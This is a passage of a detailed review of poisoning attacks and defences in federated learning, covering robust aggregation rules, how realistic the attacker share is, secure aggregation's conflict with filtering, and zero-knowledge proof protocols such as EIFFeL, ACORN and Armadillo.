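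Their argument about distance starts by supposing that the server could choose a reference and a limit such that every update within the limit was harmless and every update beyond it harmful. The server could then build a good model without any clients by searching for updates within the limit and applying them. The search would be impractically slow, but to set such a limit, the server must already know what the clients were supposed to teach it. A server that still has something to learn will therefore let some harmful updates through. An attacker can stay just inside the limit in each round and let the effects add up. If the limit is δ, then τ rounds can move the model by as much as τ × δ.

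Raynal and Troncoso tested this with 20 clients, two of them malicious, that trained a model to read handwritten digits. They tried Multi-Krum, a limit on update length, and a clipping rule for clients that exchange updates without a server. The attackers tried to set every parameter to zero. When the clients' data differed, the model learned nothing under any of the three rules, and under Multi-Krum the attackers almost reached their target. When the data were similar, the model learned but still drifted towards the target.

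They also varied the clipping limit. At 0.5 the attack made little progress in 50 rounds, but the honest clients learned nothing in that time even without an attack. At 5 the honest clients learned quickly, but when attackers were present, they took over just before round 50.

The most worrying result came from a medical test in which ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. The final model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, so its error rate was 32%, the share of patients who had the disease. That rate matched the best one in the earlier study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso had copied, so anyone who looked only at the error rate would have thought that the defence had worked.

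In a driving test with one malicious vehicle out of eleven, two of the three rules produced models that always steered straight ahead. The steering error was more than twice that of the original study. Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000, which may explain some of this gap.

Filters that test updates on data have a different weakness, because the data limits their accuracy. In another experiment with digits, one of ten honest clients tested the others' updates on its own examples. An update counted as harmful if it did badly on the whole dataset. With 10% of the training data, the client accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under one rule and 36.9% under another. It judged updates better as it got more data, but by then it had little left to learn from the others. A server with its own test data faced the same trade-off.

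The argument about distance is sound for a perfect filter, but few defences claim to be perfect. Krum guarantees only that the aggregate stays fairly near the honest average, which can hold in every round while an attacker's small pushes add up. How far an attacker can get before training ends matters in practice, and the theorem does not quantify it. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some risk of manipulation may be tolerable in advertising, though not in medicine.

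FLTrust is also hard to reconcile with the trade-off they describe. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, the server had fewer than 100 trusted digits and 60% of the clients were malicious and working together. The attackers knew the defence and all the honest updates, and they optimised their attack against the defence. The model still had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. A hundred digits are normally far too few to train a model that accurate, so the trusted data were evidently enough for judging the clients' updates even though the model still needed those updates to reach that accuracy. The trade-off may hold in general and still allow a useful defence on an easy task, provided that the trusted data resemble the clients' data.

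More recent defences are designed for clients whose data differ. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. The server reduces every update to two numbers, chosen to spread the updates out as much as possible, and looks for a dense cluster around the updates from the known honest clients. Updates from honest clients with unusual data often fall just outside this cluster. To recover them, a small generative model places artificial points along the cluster's edge, and the server runs the clustering again. An honest update that was slightly too far away may now connect to the cluster through these points, while a distant update remains outside.

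Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on digits, photographs and news recommendations, with both few and many malicious clients, and even when attackers behaved honestly in some rounds to gain trust. But they assume the attackers do not know the server's rule. Raynal and Troncoso's argument concerns an attacker who knows the rule and adapts to it, so these results do not address it. The method also requires a few trusted clients, much as FLTrust requires a trusted dataset.

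### How many clients can an attacker control?

Raynal and Troncoso let the attacker control between 9% and 20% of the clients, and Cao and colleagues allowed up to 60%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them from Google Research, objected in 2021 that nobody could control so many phones. The Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million devices. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent or build a network of infected ones. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that access could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

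They put the realistic share of malicious clients at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These figures came from surveys of the field and a discussion among experts, not from a count of infected devices.

The experiments simulated 34,000 clients for handwritten characters, 5,000 for shopping records and 1,000 for small photographs, with 25 or 50 clients in each round. They tested the strongest existing attacks and new, stronger ones. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks with a realistic share of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. Clipping protected the model about as well as the other two rules, which needed more computation. In a longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the model lost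 less than five points with clipping and nothing with the other two rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging is "highly robust" at these shares of malicious clients, but the evidence for this is much weaker. According to their introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Averaging that loses ten points is hardly robust, and the paper does not reconcile this figure with its results section, which puts the loss on characters at only about two points.

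Their measure of accuracy also makes averaging look better. They took the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined late in training could still score well. They say that one malicious update is enough to ruin an undefended model. The experiment on characters selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 2.5 of these selections would be malicious on average, and the chance of having none would be only about 8%. The good scores may therefore mostly show how far training got before the first malicious update. This objection does not affect their results for clipping, which matter more for choosing a defence.

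The experiments did not cover backdoors, so the finding that simple defences suffice applies only to attacks on overall accuracy. An appendix mentions earlier work in which mislabelled training data created a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

Later work supports the main objection. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran well-known attacks, including backdoors, on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions. Several attacks that had looked reliable became erratic or noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which could reveal them. Much of the difference came from selecting clients at random, whereas many published attacks assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having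 at least four malicious clients in a round needs to control about 70 of the 100. The chance that a particular client is picked in five given consecutive rounds is 0.001%.

Estimates of how many clients an attacker can control still vary widely. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) treats 0.01% to 10% as practical, and the upper figure is a thousand times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for model poisoning. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware could plausibly take over a significant share of clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that an attacker can run fake phones in software instead of using real ones, and conclude that federated learning is considerably less robust than people had thought.

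Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assumed that the operator keeps fake clients out, so whether 0.01% is realistic depends heavily on how well a service checks that each client is a genuine device. An operator has good reason to rely on clipping against attacks on accuracy if its checks are strong, but not if anyone can join.

The calculation is also different for organisations, because one member of a small group can make up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning unlikely here, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They tested only data poisoning, with 50 organisations, and found that it had no effect even on a plain average. Contracts and professional maintenance are reasons to trust the members, but they would not protect the model if one of them cheated.

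Software for federated learning reflects a similar confidence in clients. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms from companies and universities, some meant only for simulations. All 14 offer at least one technique for protecting privacy, but only three list a robust aggregation rule.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe one plausible way to control more than 10% of an app's clients, which is to work for the company that makes the app. But such an insider could probably control the server too, and then no filter on the server would help.

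## Does hiding updates rule out filtering them?

Secure aggregation removes the server's view of single updates, and the filters that catch poisoning need that view. The argument that no system can have both rests on three premises:

- The server may learn only the sum of the updates.
- Telling a poisoned update from a clean one takes information about single updates.
- The server is the party that has to tell them apart.

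If all three hold, no server can both hide its clients' updates and filter them. The most direct statement of this conflict is from Nguyen and Thai (2022), who wrote that a server cannot run a defence on any single update without violating the security model of secure aggregation, which forbids inspecting updates.

Others had already given this warning, in stronger and weaker forms. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that secure aggregation makes it impossible to detect that a round includes a malicious model or to find out who submitted it. In their 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues wrote only that secure aggregation generally makes defences against such models harder, and that it was unclear which robust rules could work with it. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*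 still called this unclear in September 2026.

### Two rounds with the same sum

The five clients in the earlier example sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, which add up to 54. If five honest clients each sent 10.8, their updates would also add up to 54.

Under secure aggregation the server receives 54 in both rounds, so any test it runs on that number gives the same result for both, however much computing power it has. Accepting 54 lets in the attacker's 50, while rejecting it discards five honest updates in the other round. The server cannot compute the median from the sum either, because the median is 1.0 in one round and 10.8 in the other. The same argument applies to updates with millions of entries, because replacing every update with the round's average leaves the sum unchanged.

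Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) go further in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, claiming that defences need the exact values of individual updates. This is too strong, since norm clipping can work from an update's length alone. But the example still shows that a filter needs something besides the sum of the updates.

A server might know from experience that honest updates at this stage are close to 1, so a sum of 54 would look suspicious. An attacker can avoid suspicion by sending 2.0 instead of 50. The sum is then 6, the same as if five honest clients had each sent 1.2. Even when the server is right to suspect an attack, it cannot tell from the sum which of the five clients sent the 50.

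### Sums over small groups

Hiding individual updates does not require limiting the server to a single total. If the server sees a separate sum for each group of four clients, it can compare the sums but still cannot read any one update directly. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the conflict between privacy and filtering as a matter of degree, in which stronger privacy often leaves a filter less to observe.

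*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the clients into random subgroups that last for one round, and lets the server see part of each subgroup's combined model. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) uses random clusters of four or five clients, and the server can apply Krum, the median or FLTrust to the cluster sums. Small clusters also help with the hardware, because *CQSA*'s secure aggregation relies on entangled quantum states, which become unreliable when many clients share one.

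Grouping updates into clusters makes the defence much less robust. The median of single updates withstands any malicious minority, but a cluster of five is clean only if all five members are honest. If 13% of clients are malicious and clusters are formed at random, about half of the clusters contain an attacker. Rejecting a cluster also discards its honest members' updates.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) lets the groups overlap so that the server can work out which clients are to blame. The idea comes from group testing, which dates from 1943. A laboratory looking for a few infected people can mix samples from several people and test the mixture once, and a negative result clears the whole group.

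Their smallest example has five clients in two overlapping groups, one with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other with clients 2, 3 and 5. Each group runs secure aggregation separately, and the server tests the two resulting models for signs of poisoning. If the tests are accurate and only the first group fails, clients 2, 3 and 5 are not malicious, so client 1, client 4 or both must be. If both groups fail, client 2 could be the only attacker, or each group could have a different attacker. Using more groups reduces this ambiguity. The server excludes the clients it considers malicious and runs ordinary secure aggregation over the others.

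In their experiments, the server uses 100 labelled examples of its own to measure the accuracy of each group's model. It also condenses the parameters of one layer into a single number, so each group becomes a point with two coordinates. Groups with the same number of malicious members tend to lie close together, so the server clusters the points. It treats the most accurate cluster as clean and all other groups as contaminated.

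Because tests can be wrong, the server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, given all the results. To do this, it assumes that each test errs 5% of the time and estimates the number of malicious clients from how many groups passed. A "count" version of FedGT removes the estimated number of clients, starting with the most suspicious. A "threshold" version removes every client whose probability of being malicious exceeds a set limit.

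### How well group testing works

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed 8 groups of 4, and the server ran the group test only once. In one experiment, five malicious clients labelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model misclassified 38.4% of horses as deer. The count version reduced this to 18.6% and the threshold version to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% achieved when the server was given the attackers' identities.

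The threshold version managed this partly by removing honest clients as well. Its overall accuracy was 76.5%, below the 78.1% of the undefended model. The loss was larger on images of skin lesions, where the clients' data differed, because group tests can also mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. The attackers in this case labelled melanomas as moles. With five attackers, the threshold version cut the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. The count version did better overall, cutting the share to 22.7% and raising the average accuracy to 61.4%.

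All these attackers mislabelled data from the start. An attacker who started after the single test would have escaped detection. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the server can repeat the test in every round, but that this requires more communication. With 15 clients, a round with group tests requires about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation.

Group size sets the balance between privacy and filtering. With groups of one, the server sees every client's update, and with a single group of all clients, it sees only the sum. Larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to include a malicious client, and the server needs groups without one to identify any client as benign. If every group fails the test, FedGT flags all the clients. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen group has no malicious clients when 6 of 30 clients are malicious.

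| Clients in the group | Chance that none of them is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 15 | 1% |
| 30 | 0% |

Xhemrishi and colleagues ran a test with 30 clients, 6 of them malicious, in 12 overlapping groups of 6. On average, fewer than three groups would have no malicious clients. The threshold version still performed about as well as a server that knew which clients were malicious, which shows how much the overlap helps.

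Overlapping groups can also let the server learn about fewer clients than each group contains. If every pair of the three clients in the masking example forms a group, their updates of 5, 7 and 9 give the server sums of 12, 14 and 16. It can add 12 and 14, subtract 16 and halve the result to get 5, the first client's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore choose the groups so that every combination of the sums still mixes updates from at least four clients in the test with 15 clients, and at least six in the test with 30. They conclude that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among that minimum number of clients.

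Their proof covers only the group sums. Suppose the server in the five-client example excludes client 1 and then asks the other four for the total of the same updates. It can subtract the sum for clients 2, 3 and 5 to get client 4's update. To avoid this, the server has to wait for new updates before it requests the total.

A group of four also gives each client little privacy. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered about 40% of the sentences from a sum over four clients. Clients that train on little data would need much larger groups, and the test works worst in those groups.

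### Showing the update and hiding the sender

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues let the server see every update in full, but not who sent it, so the server can run any filter on the updates. A client encrypts its update for the server and hands it to another client, which randomly either submits it or passes it on. Each client has a reputation score, kept by other clients, that rises when it produces good updates and falls when it produces bad ones. The scheme assumes that most clients are rational and want a good model.

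Hiding an update's route protects clients only if the update does not identify its sender. The simple division described at the start needs only one update, although Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that attacks on clients' data need to link several from the same client. If the data contain a name or a telephone number, hiding the route does not help.

### Testing the new model

A server that sees only the sum of the updates can still check a round by testing the new model. If the model suddenly gets worse at recognising cars, something has probably gone wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues were right that the sum does not show who sent a malicious update, but they were too pessimistic about detecting that a round contains one.

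*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients run this test. After each round, the server sends the new model and the last 21 accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs the models on its own data. For every class, such as cars, it records how often each model misses a car and how often it labels something else a car. Honest training usually changes these error rates little from round to round. If the latest change stands out from the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server returns to the previous model.

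In their experiment with small photographs, a single attacker planted a backdoor that made the model mistake cars in front of striped walls for birds. None of the voting clients had such pictures, but when five votes were enough to reject a model, they caught every poisoned round because the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary pictures. The clients wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds, compared with 11% to 19% for a server that ran the same test alone on its own data.

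Some attackers ran the test on their own data beforehand to make sure their model would pass. The voting clients missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two. When the server did the checking alone, it missed a third of them in two settings. Attackers find it hard to prepare for data they have never seen, and the clients hold much more of it than the server does.

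However, the method needs careful tuning. On handwritten characters, the clients caught all the attacks with a comparison window of 20 earlier models but none with a window of 10. A longer history also means more data to download. In these experiments, the download was about 200 megabytes per selected client, or about 20 megabytes with compression.

Voters can also be malicious. Andreina and colleagues found that, in the worst case, half of the honest voters misjudged a poisoned model. If three of ten voters were attackers, an average of 3.5 of the seven honest voters would then be right, slightly more than the number of attackers. With four attackers, only three honest voters would be right, and the attackers would outnumber them.

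BaFFLe can catch poisoning that noticeably changes the model's errors on the voters' data. It will miss a backdoor that doesn't affect those errors, and it may miss damage that accumulates slowly, because each change only has to resemble the changes before it.

Voting cannot identify which client sent the poison. When the clients reject a model, the server discards the honest updates along with the poisoned one, and the attacker can try again, which makes training easy to obstruct. The test with photographs had 100 clients, and the server chose ten of them for each round. If ten of the 100 were malicious and sent poison whenever they were chosen, only 33% of rounds would be free of attackers, and a vote that caught every poisoned model would discard the other two thirds.

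### Finding the culprit over many rounds

A server that records who took part in each round can gradually narrow down the suspects. Random selection creates overlapping groups, as in FedGT, but over successive rounds. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) uses these groups to score clients. Every client in a round gains a point if the model improved more than in the previous round, loses a point if the model improved less than in the next round, and loses another if the model got worse.

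In a test with five clients, two taking part in each round, an attacker that sent the exact opposite of its true gradient scored 23 to 27 points below the honest clients after 100 rounds. With 100 clients, ten taking part in each round, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points. The method is therefore much more promising for a few organisations than for phones, most of which also take part only once.

Pejó and colleagues mainly present the score as a privacy leak. In other experiments, they gave each client a different share of wrong labels, and the score ranked the clients by data quality better than chance. A curious server could use the score to learn which hospital keeps poor records, without breaking secure aggregation. To prevent this, they suggest having every client take part in every round, or hiding who took part. Either measure would protect the hospital, but would also remove the server's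 evidence against an attacker.

### Moving the check away from the server

Neither privacy nor robustness requires the server to do the filtering, which is the remaining premise. Xhemrishi and colleagues compared FedGT with a method by Pillutla and colleagues that uses secure aggregation to approximate the geometric median, a robust rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median.

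The server starts with a guess. Each client measures the distance between its own update and the guess, then weights the update by 1 divided by that distance. Secure aggregation adds up the weighted updates and, separately, the weights. The server divides the first total by the second to get a better guess. If the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, a server that starts at their mean of 10.8 moves to 3.9, then 1.8, then 1.2. The server receives a few differently weighted sums instead of one, but never an individual client's update.

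In the test with horses and deer, this method only reduced the attack's success from 38.4% to 25.2%. It did better when five attackers mislabelled everything, with the model reaching 78.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for FedGT's threshold version and 49.1% without a defence.

But the method relies on each client to calculate its weight honestly. The attacker in the example can claim a huge weight and drag the guess towards 50, and the masks will hide the false weight. Clients that filter their own updates therefore need to prove that they did it correctly. Nguyen and Thai's protocol lets them do this with zero-knowledge proofs. Alternatively, several parties can run the filter jointly, so that none of them sees an update.

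The incompatibility argument thus holds only for a server that sees just one sum of the clients' updates and must do all the filtering itself. It no longer applies if the server sees something else or another party does the filtering, but either change leaves open which parties may collude. In Nguyen and Thai's threat model, clients may be malicious and the curious server may collude with some of them.

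In *SMTFL* (2025), clients form groups of three and combine their gradients within the group. Normally neither the server nor any other client sees a client's exact gradient, but group members who collude with the server can expose it. In FedGT, the server can likewise work out a client's update if the other three members of that client's group collude with the server. Two servers can jointly run a filter that hides every update from each of them, but they can still recover all the updates if they share what they know.

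## Proving that a hidden update is acceptable

Clients can run a filter on their own updates before hiding them, but the server needs proof that they ran it correctly. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs provide this without revealing the update.

### Fixing a number without showing it

A commitment is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Nguyen and Thai and Ma and colleagues both use Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number m, a client picks a random number r and publishes

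gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public. The arithmetic wraps round, as it did with the masks. Take g = 2, h = 3 and a modulus of 23. A client that commits to 3 with r = 5 computes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 23. It publishes 12.

Nobody can learn anything about the client's number from the 12, because it could also be a commitment to 4 with r = 9, or to any other number from 0 to 10 with a suitable r. The client still cannot switch to a different number, as long as it cannot work out the matching r. With a modulus of 23, anyone can find the 9 by trial. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method on today's computers would find a matching r.

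The server can also add up committed numbers without learning them. Suppose another client commits to 4 with r = 2 and publishes 6. The product of the two commitments is 12 × 6 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. A commitment to 3 + 4 = 7 with r = 5 + 2 = 7 is also 3. A client can commit to a whole update in a single value by using a separate public number for each entry.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. An honest client can always prove a true statement, while a cheating client can prove a false one only with a small probability, called the soundness error.

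The protocols below mostly follow one pattern. The client commits to its update, proves that the committed update meets a public condition, and sends the update masked or encrypted. The server checks the proofs, multiplies the accepted commitments, and checks that the product matches a commitment to the sum it got from secure aggregation. Without this last check, a client could prove that a harmless update is acceptable and then send a different one. Some protocols prevent this instead by having each client prove that its hidden message contains the committed update.

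### Checking a length of at most 5

Suppose the server accepts updates with a length of at most 5, so the squares of the entries may add up to at most 25. For a client with the update (1, 2, 2), the squares add up to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, which leaves 25 − 9 = 16. The client has to prove to the server that this difference isn't negative without revealing it.

*Armadillo*, the protocol by Ma and colleagues, uses the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is. Suppose the client's update is (1, 2, 2) and the maximum allowed length is 5. The squared length is 9, which is 16 below the limit of 25. The client writes 16 as 4² + 0² + 0² + 0², commits to the seven numbers 1, 2, 2, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and proves that their squares add up to 25. The server learns that the update's length is at most 5, but not the length itself.

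A client with the update (30, 40, 0) would need four squares that add up to 25 − 2,500 = −2,475, but squares can't add up to a negative number.

In modular arithmetic, however, such numbers do exist. The proof works with committed numbers, so it shows only that the two sides are equal after wrapping round. With a modulus of 1,009, the client can include 22, 8, 2 and 0. The squares of all seven numbers then add up to 2,500 + 484 + 64 + 4 = 3,052, which is 3 × 1,009 + 25, so the total wraps round to 25 and the update passes.

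The client must also prove that each of the seven numbers is small. If none is larger than 8, their squares add up to at most 7 × 64 = 448, which is too little to wrap round. Honest clients never need a number above 5, so they would pass this check, but the attacker's 30, 40 and 22 would fail it. This second proof need not be exact. Armadillo uses one that takes little computation but may let through numbers many times larger than its nominal limit, which is harmless because the real modulus has 253 bits.

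The update (3, −4, 0) still passes both proofs. Its squares add up to exactly 25, so the client adds four zeros. If honest training would have given (−3, 4, 0), the client has sent the opposite. An update and its opposite have the same length, so any limit on length that allows one also allows the other.

### A backdoor test that clients run themselves

Nguyen and Thai use the same pattern with a condition more closely tied to actual harm. Their clients encrypt their updates with a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. Each client holds a share of the decryption key, and any t clients can decrypt together. The server multiplies the encrypted updates and decrypts the product with the help of t clients, so it learns only the sum of the updates.

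Before sending anything, each client tests its own model for a backdoor. The test adapts an earlier defence based on the assumption that backdoors sit in neurons (the units of a network) that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The client runs the model on a set of validation examples, finds the neuron with the lowest average activity and removes it. If accuracy then drops by a set amount, even the least active neuron was contributing to it, so Nguyen and Thai conclude that no idle neuron is left to hold a backdoor.

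An honest model with one idle neuron would fail this test, so honest clients have to remove such neurons first. The conclusion also holds only if attackers use idle neurons, because a backdoor in neurons that the normal task also needs would pass.

To prove that it ran the test, the client simulates three parties running it together with a multi-party computation protocol. It splits its update into three random parts that add up to the whole and gives one to each party. The client records everything each party saw and commits to the three records. It then opens two of them, and the server checks that they agree. Any two records together reveal nothing about the update.

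If the client faked the result, at least one of the three possible pairs of records conflicts. The server sees that pair with probability at least 1/3, so a cheating client passes with probability at most 2/3. After λ repetitions, the soundness error is (2/3)^λ.

Nguyen and Thai timed this on a three-layer network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image dataset. A client took just over five minutes to run the seven repetitions needed for a soundness error of 0.06, and about seven minutes to reach 0.03. The server checked the proofs of 100 clients at the 0.03 level in about 3.5 minutes.

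An error of 0.03 would let through about one false proof in 33, and the published protocol is weaker than that. To save a round of messages, the client determines which two records to open by hashing its commitments. An attacker who gets a pair that would expose the false proof can draw new random parts and hash again. Each repetition has its own hash, so the attacker needs only 1.5 attempts per repetition on average, however many repetitions the server demands. The server could prevent this by choosing the pairs itself. One hash could instead cover all the repetitions, but then the error would have to be far smaller. An error of one in a million requires 35 repetitions, or about 27 minutes at the measured speed.

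The final comparison has a flaw too, because Nguyen and Thai have the server collect the random number r behind each client's commitment when it needs only the total. If the server knows that r = 5 in the earlier example, it can commit to 0, 1, 2 and 3 with that r and find that 3 gives 12, the client's commitment. If each entry of an update has its own commitment, a curious server could recover the whole update this way. The clients could prevent this by also using secure aggregation to add up their random numbers.

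### Removing a cheat or stopping the round

If a client sends a false proof, the server can identify that client. A client that uses the wrong mask is harder to catch, because the server may notice only that the final sum doesn't match the commitments. The server can then abandon the round or try to find the culprit and continue without it.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds proofs to mask-based secure aggregation. Each client proves that its update's length or largest entry is within a limit. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system in which the size of a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements. But each client also sends a separate commitment for every entry, so its messages are still large. The server has to abort the round if it detects a client cheating.

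*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a failed check stops the round, a single malicious client can fail on purpose every time and prevent the model from being trained. Its protocol therefore removes the updates that fail the check and adds up the rest.

In EIFFeL, the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and gives one share of each to every other client. If up to m clients are malicious, any m + 1 clients have enough shares to check a proof, while m colluding clients learn nothing. Malicious checkers may submit false shares to get an honest client excluded. The server can correct for this with an error-correcting code, because the honest clients' shares all lie on one curve and false shares do not. This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The clients then add up their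 shares of the accepted updates, and the server recovers only the sum.

EIFFeL can check any public condition that clients can express in additions and multiplications, which covers much more than an update's length. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, it trained a model on MNIST to the same accuracy as training without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. It uses a lot of bandwidth because every client sends every other client a share as large as its own update.

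*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduces this overhead. A client can commit to an update with any number of entries using 256 bits, and one proof covers all the entries. The client can prove limits on the update's length and largest entry. It can also prove that at most k entries are 1 and the rest are 0, which is useful for counting how many people chose each option. Proving a limit on the largest of 250,000 entries takes under 80 seconds on a laptop.

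ACORN comes in two versions. In ACORN-detect, the clients jointly prove that their masks cancel, and a single cheating client stops the round. In ACORN-robust, the two clients that share a mask each commit to it. If their commitments differ, one of them has cheated, and the server can find out which. Two malicious clients that share a mask could hide each other's cheating, so every client has to commit before it knows which clients it shares masks with. Finding all the cheating clients takes several rounds of messages, and the number of rounds grows with the number of clients.

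Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo to avoid these extra rounds. Each client encrypts its long update with a short key of 256 numbers. The server adds the encrypted updates to get an encryption of their sum, which the sum of the keys decrypts. The clients therefore only need to add their short keys in secret, which a committee of clients does using secret shares.

Each client proves that it encrypted the committed update correctly, that the update is within the limits and that the shares of its key are consistent with each other. A client could still send one committee member a wrong share. That member then shows the share to the server, which encrypts it again and compares the result with the original message, so a member cannot invent a complaint. The server tells every committee member to leave out the cheating client, and the members add up the remaining shares. If some members report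 false totals, the server can correct them, much as in EIFFeL.

The next table compares these protocols. The data sizes are Bell and colleagues' figures for 1,000 clients with updates of about 262,000 entries each, where an unprotected update takes 0.7 megabytes. They extrapolated the EIFFeL figure from smaller tests. The message round counts come from Ma and colleagues.

| Protocol | Condition proved | Message rounds | Cost for each client | After a cheat |
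|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Length or largest entry | 6 | More than 51 MB | The round aborts |
| EIFFeL | Any public condition built from additions and multiplications | 4 | About 240 GB | The server removes the update |
| ACORN-detect | Length, largest entry or number of ones | 7 | 1.0 MB | The round aborts |
| ACORN-robust | Length, largest entry or number of ones | 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients | 1.4 MB | The server removes the update |
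| Armadillo | Length and largest entry | 3 | 3 to 18 seconds of computing for 1,000 to 16,000 entries | The server removes the update |

### Why message rounds matter

With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust usually finishes within 9 rounds of messages if 1% of the clients are malicious, 11 if 5% are and 13 if 10% are. Armadillo always takes 3 rounds. In each round, the server has to wait for clients to answer, and some never do. A protocol that tolerates a total dropout of 15% fails if 1% of the clients drop out in each of 20 rounds. The server can lose fewer clients by waiting longer, but this makes every round slower.

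Ma and colleagues estimate that the server would spend 12 seconds waiting with Armadillo and 90 to 130 seconds with ACORN-robust. With computation included, they estimate that Armadillo would be five to seven times as fast. The delays are simulated. ACORN-robust had no implementation to measure, so they counted its operations and timed those. Armadillo certainly needs fewer rounds, but how many seconds that saves depends on how quickly real phones respond.

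Most of a client's computing time in Armadillo goes into proofs. For an update with about 1,000 entries, the length proof took 0.09 seconds and the proof for the largest entry took 1.74 seconds. With about 16,000 entries, they took 1.26 and 14.12 seconds. Proving correct encryption and sharing added about 2 seconds. The times roughly double when the number of entries doubles. At that rate, the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters mentioned at the start would need about 28 minutes on one processor thread in every round.

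Ma and colleagues intend Armadillo for small models (up to about a million entries) on phones. They exclude large language models, which they consider impractical to train this way.

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does not use zero-knowledge proofs. Each client adds a single mask from a limited range, and the aggregating servers or clients measure the length of the masked update. If the mask is small, a very long update remains very long after masking. The method also tightens the limits as training progresses and honest updates shrink. The paper reports that the method resisted attacks completely even when half of the clients sent poisoned updates.

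The saving reduces privacy, because a mask that leaves an update's length readable also leaves much of the update readable. As the small masking example showed, a mask hides an update fully only if the mask can take any value and the sum wraps round. Liu and colleagues instead keep the mask below a set percentage of the model. If an entry is 5 and the mask is at most 10% of that, the masked value lies between 4.5 and 5.5, so the recipient learns most of what the mask was meant to hide.

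### What a limit on length achieves

Most of these protocols prove that an update's size is within a limit, so their value depends on which attacks such a limit prevents. The server can't clip an update it doesn't see, so honest clients clip their own updates and prove that the results are within the limit.

Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on the length of updates against backdoors, using handwritten digits and small photographs, with 30 and 40 clients in each round. Without the limit, a single malicious client that took part once could plant a backdoor by scaling its update by a factor of 30 or 100. The limit prevented the backdoor, even when the attacker knew the limit and used any of three attacks designed to work within it.

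One malicious client then took part in every round. Without a limit, the backdoor worked on more than 95% of the targeted digits and more than 80% of the targeted photographs. A suitable limit also prevented this, with almost no loss of accuracy on the model's normal task.

These backdoors affected common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars. Limits on the length of updates did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written with a bar or aeroplanes in the colours of Southwest Airlines. Many honest clients have pictures of ordinary sevens, so their updates counteract a false label, but few or none have pictures of Southwest planes, so little or nothing counteracts even a small malicious update.

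Lycklama and colleagues trace this to memorisation. Real data contain many rare cases, and a model has to memorise some of them to be accurate. A model that can learn to recognise a rare disease from one hospital's data can also learn a false label from one attacker, and a stricter limit would suppress both.

### Who chooses the condition?

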